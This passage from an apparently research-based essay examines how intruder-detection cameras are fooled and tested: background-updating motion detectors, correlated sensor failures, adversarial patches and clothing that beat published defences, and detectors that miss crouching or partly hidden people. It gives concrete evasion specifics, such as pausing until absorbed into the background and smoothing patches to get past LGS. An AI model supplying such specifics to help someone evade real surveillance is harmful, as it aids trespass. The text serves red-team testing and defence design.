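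### Looking for movement instead of people

The box fooled a detector that was looking for people. A simple motion detector would probably have noticed it. One kind compares each new picture I with a stored picture B of the empty scene, and raises an alarm when enough pixels p satisfy

|I(p) − B(p)| > T

where T is the threshold. Any disguise that changes many pixels will set it off, so the developers don't have to think of each one in advance.

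Daylight changes the scene too, so the program gradually updates its stored picture:

new B = (1 − a)B + aI

If a is 0.01 and the program updates once a second, half of the difference caused by a motionless object disappears after 69 seconds, and 95% after five minutes. A box that stops for long enough therefore becomes part of the background. Lowering a slows this process, but moving shadows then cause more alarms. Testers should include very slow crossings and long pauses, which a test of a person detector might leave out.

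The main drawback of a motion detector is that it produces more nuisance alarms. Suppose a site has 40 cameras, and each produces 0.3 nuisance alarms a day with a person detector and five with a motion detector. Switching to motion detectors would raise the total from 12 a day to 200, or about one every seven minutes. That may still be acceptable for a strip between two fences where nothing should move, but a motion detector would be useless in a busy traffic circle.

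The person detector can sort these alarms so that the guard looks at the likely people first but still gets to the box. This is safer than letting it cancel every alarm where it finds no person. Cancelling would reduce the number of alarms, but it would bring back the original weakness because the detector would cancel the alarm for the box.

Sandia's algorithm for detecting deliberate motion towards a site is a more refined version of this repair. There seem to be no published figures on how well it or a simpler motion detector detects people in disguise.

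### Combining sensors

Suppose two sensors each detect 90% of intruders and fail independently. If either can raise the alarm, the system misses an intruder only when both sensors do:

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

If both have to agree, it detects

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The effect on needless alarms is the opposite. Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of a needless alarm in any given hour, again independently. The table also includes a system with three such sensors that raises the alarm when at least two agree:

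| Rule | Intruders detected | Hours with a needless alarm, per day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 1.2 |
| Either of two | 99% | 2.3 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.06 |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.17 |

With the third sensor, the system can outperform a single sensor in both respects, but there is more equipment to buy and maintain.

All of this depends on independence. Suppose one intruder in ten uses a trick that both sensors always miss, and both always detect the other nine. Each sensor still detects 90% of intruders, but the pair also detects only 90% under either rule. The second sensor has added nothing. If every intruder learns the trick, the pair detects nobody. For cases in between, the chance that both sensors miss is

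q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is each sensor's chance of missing and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With q at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the chance is 5.5%, so the either-sensor rule detects 94.5% instead of 99%. Testers can estimate ρ by recording what both sensors do on every crossing, instead of testing them on separate days.

The rule for combining sensors matters when a trick beats only one of them. If the trick lowers the camera's detection rate to 10% and leaves the radar's at 90%, a system in which either sensor can raise the alarm still detects 91% of intruders, assuming the two sensors detect independently. If both must agree, the system detects only 9%.

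*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a system that recognises people by how their clothing reflects different wavelengths of light, and ignores their shape. In one test scene with unusual postures, an ordinary neural network detected the person only intermittently, while HitoMi-Cam kept following him. Because the two have different weaknesses, they would work well together against somersaults, but poorly against a cardboard box, which hides both the body and the clothes.

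Visible-light and infrared cameras are a more common pair, but researchers have already made clothing meant to evade both. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that a defence developed for one camera or one kind of light often fails with another. A team that adds a thermal camera therefore can't assume that a filter built for colour pictures will also protect the new camera.

### Opponents who know about the repair

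In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

The table below gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN with various defences. The first column of results comes from Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, which used patches computed on undefended detectors. The other two columns come from Li and colleagues, who computed their patterns with full knowledge of each defence.

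| Defence | How it works | Patches that ignore the defence | Patch made to beat the defence | Clothing texture made to beat the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46 | 37 | 0.2 |
| LGS | Smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness | 81 | 24 | 3.9 |
| SAC | Finds patches with a second network and removes them | 66 | 57 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | Removes areas with unusually dense detail | 68 | 64 | 2.3 |
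| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a network trained on natural-looking ones too | 86 | 47 | 2.2 |
| PBCAT | Trains the detector against new patterns | Not tested | 78 | 60 |

The teams used different pictures and patches, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the fall for LGS is too large to dismiss: it looks excellent in the first column and worse than no defence in the second. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker can get past LGS by making the pattern smoother, because LGS detects sharp changes. Jedi held up better against the patch because it relies on the detail in the pattern, which patches need in order to work, so an attacker who reduces that detail also weakens the patch.

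A larger patch can also defeat a defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. FNC helped against a patch with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. It no longer helped when they made the sides 50% longer and computed the pattern specifically to defeat it.

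They then computed patterns for one shirt and one pair of trousers to fool several defended versions of Faster R-CNN at once. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of pictures. With each of nine defences, including LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, it still missed them in more than 64%. An attacker who doesn't know which of these defences a camera uses could therefore still go undetected in most pictures.

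PBCAT was not among the nine. Three of its designers also worked on the clothes, so they know how to break a defence. But it would be more reassuring if an outside team had tried to break PBCAT and failed.

The same reasoning applies to boxes and fences. A red team should know what the developers changed and have time to practise against it. If the team learns that a motion detector updates its background, it will try waiting. If it learns that the developers added cardboard boxes to the training data, it will probably bring something else. Repeating only the old trick would miss both weaknesses.

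The testers should still try the old trick, because the repair may not work. They should also repeat the ordinary crossings and the recording of nuisance alarms with the new software. If retraining raises the detection of boxes from 0% to 95% but lowers the detection of crawlers from 95% to 80%, most sites would be worse off, since crawling is a far more likely tactic. Aragon and colleagues recommend periodic tests throughout a system's working life to check that its performance hasn't declined, and a software update is a good occasion for one.

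These tests should also include poor-quality pictures. Kumar and Agarwal found that patches became more effective when graininess was added to the pictures containing them. Against ResNet-50, a network that classifies whole pictures, the patches' success rate rose from 7% to about 30%. A defence that works on clean pictures may therefore do worse with a noisy camera at night.

### Current detectors on crouching and hidden people

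No one seems to have published a repeat of the Marines' game with a current detector. Researchers have measured parts of the same weakness, but with people who weren't trying to hide.

The closest test is a simulation by Agarwal and colleagues. They placed computer models of workers in 200 construction scenes, first standing and then in postures copied from real pictures, including kneeling and bending. The positions, cameras and lighting stayed the same. YOLO11s, a recent small detector that they had trained further on 200 photographs, found 55% of the standing workers. Its detection rate fell by about 17 percentage points when the workers changed posture.

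A crouching person takes up less of the picture, but this smaller height explains only part of the drop in detection. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 130 of the workers, all clearly separated from others. Detection was 29 points lower in the new postures. The gap was 18 points when the researchers shrank the standing workers to the same height, and 25 points when they enlarged the posed workers instead.

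The detector performed poorly even on standing workers, and changing the computer models of people affected its detection rate as much as changing their posture did. The exact figures may not apply to a well-trained product, but the direction of the result is consistent with distribution shift, the usual explanation for the Marines' success.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested OWLv2, a vision-language model that searches a picture for whatever the user names, using the words "person" and "worker". Its detection rate fell by about 15 points with the change of posture and by 10 when the heights matched. In the smaller group of 130, the results were too uncertain to show a difference. Training on a wide range of pictures and words may reduce the weakness, but this test gives no reason to think such training has removed it.

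The best evidence on detecting partly hidden people comes from tests of pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hiding the joints of the lower body raised the share of missed pedestrians by an average of 21 percentage points. Hiding joints of the upper body raised it by 12 points, and hiding parts of the head by only 5. The detectors were also more likely to miss people whose legs were together. They apparently rely heavily on the legs, which may help explain why a Marine behind a fir tree went undetected even though his smile was visible.

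Some newer vision-language models can answer open questions about a picture, so a guard's computer could use one to check images for anything odd. Such a model might well flag a box moving across a road. To test this, a team would need a few volunteers, some boxes, a current model and someone walking normally as a control. The team would also have to count how often the model flags something when nothing is wrong.
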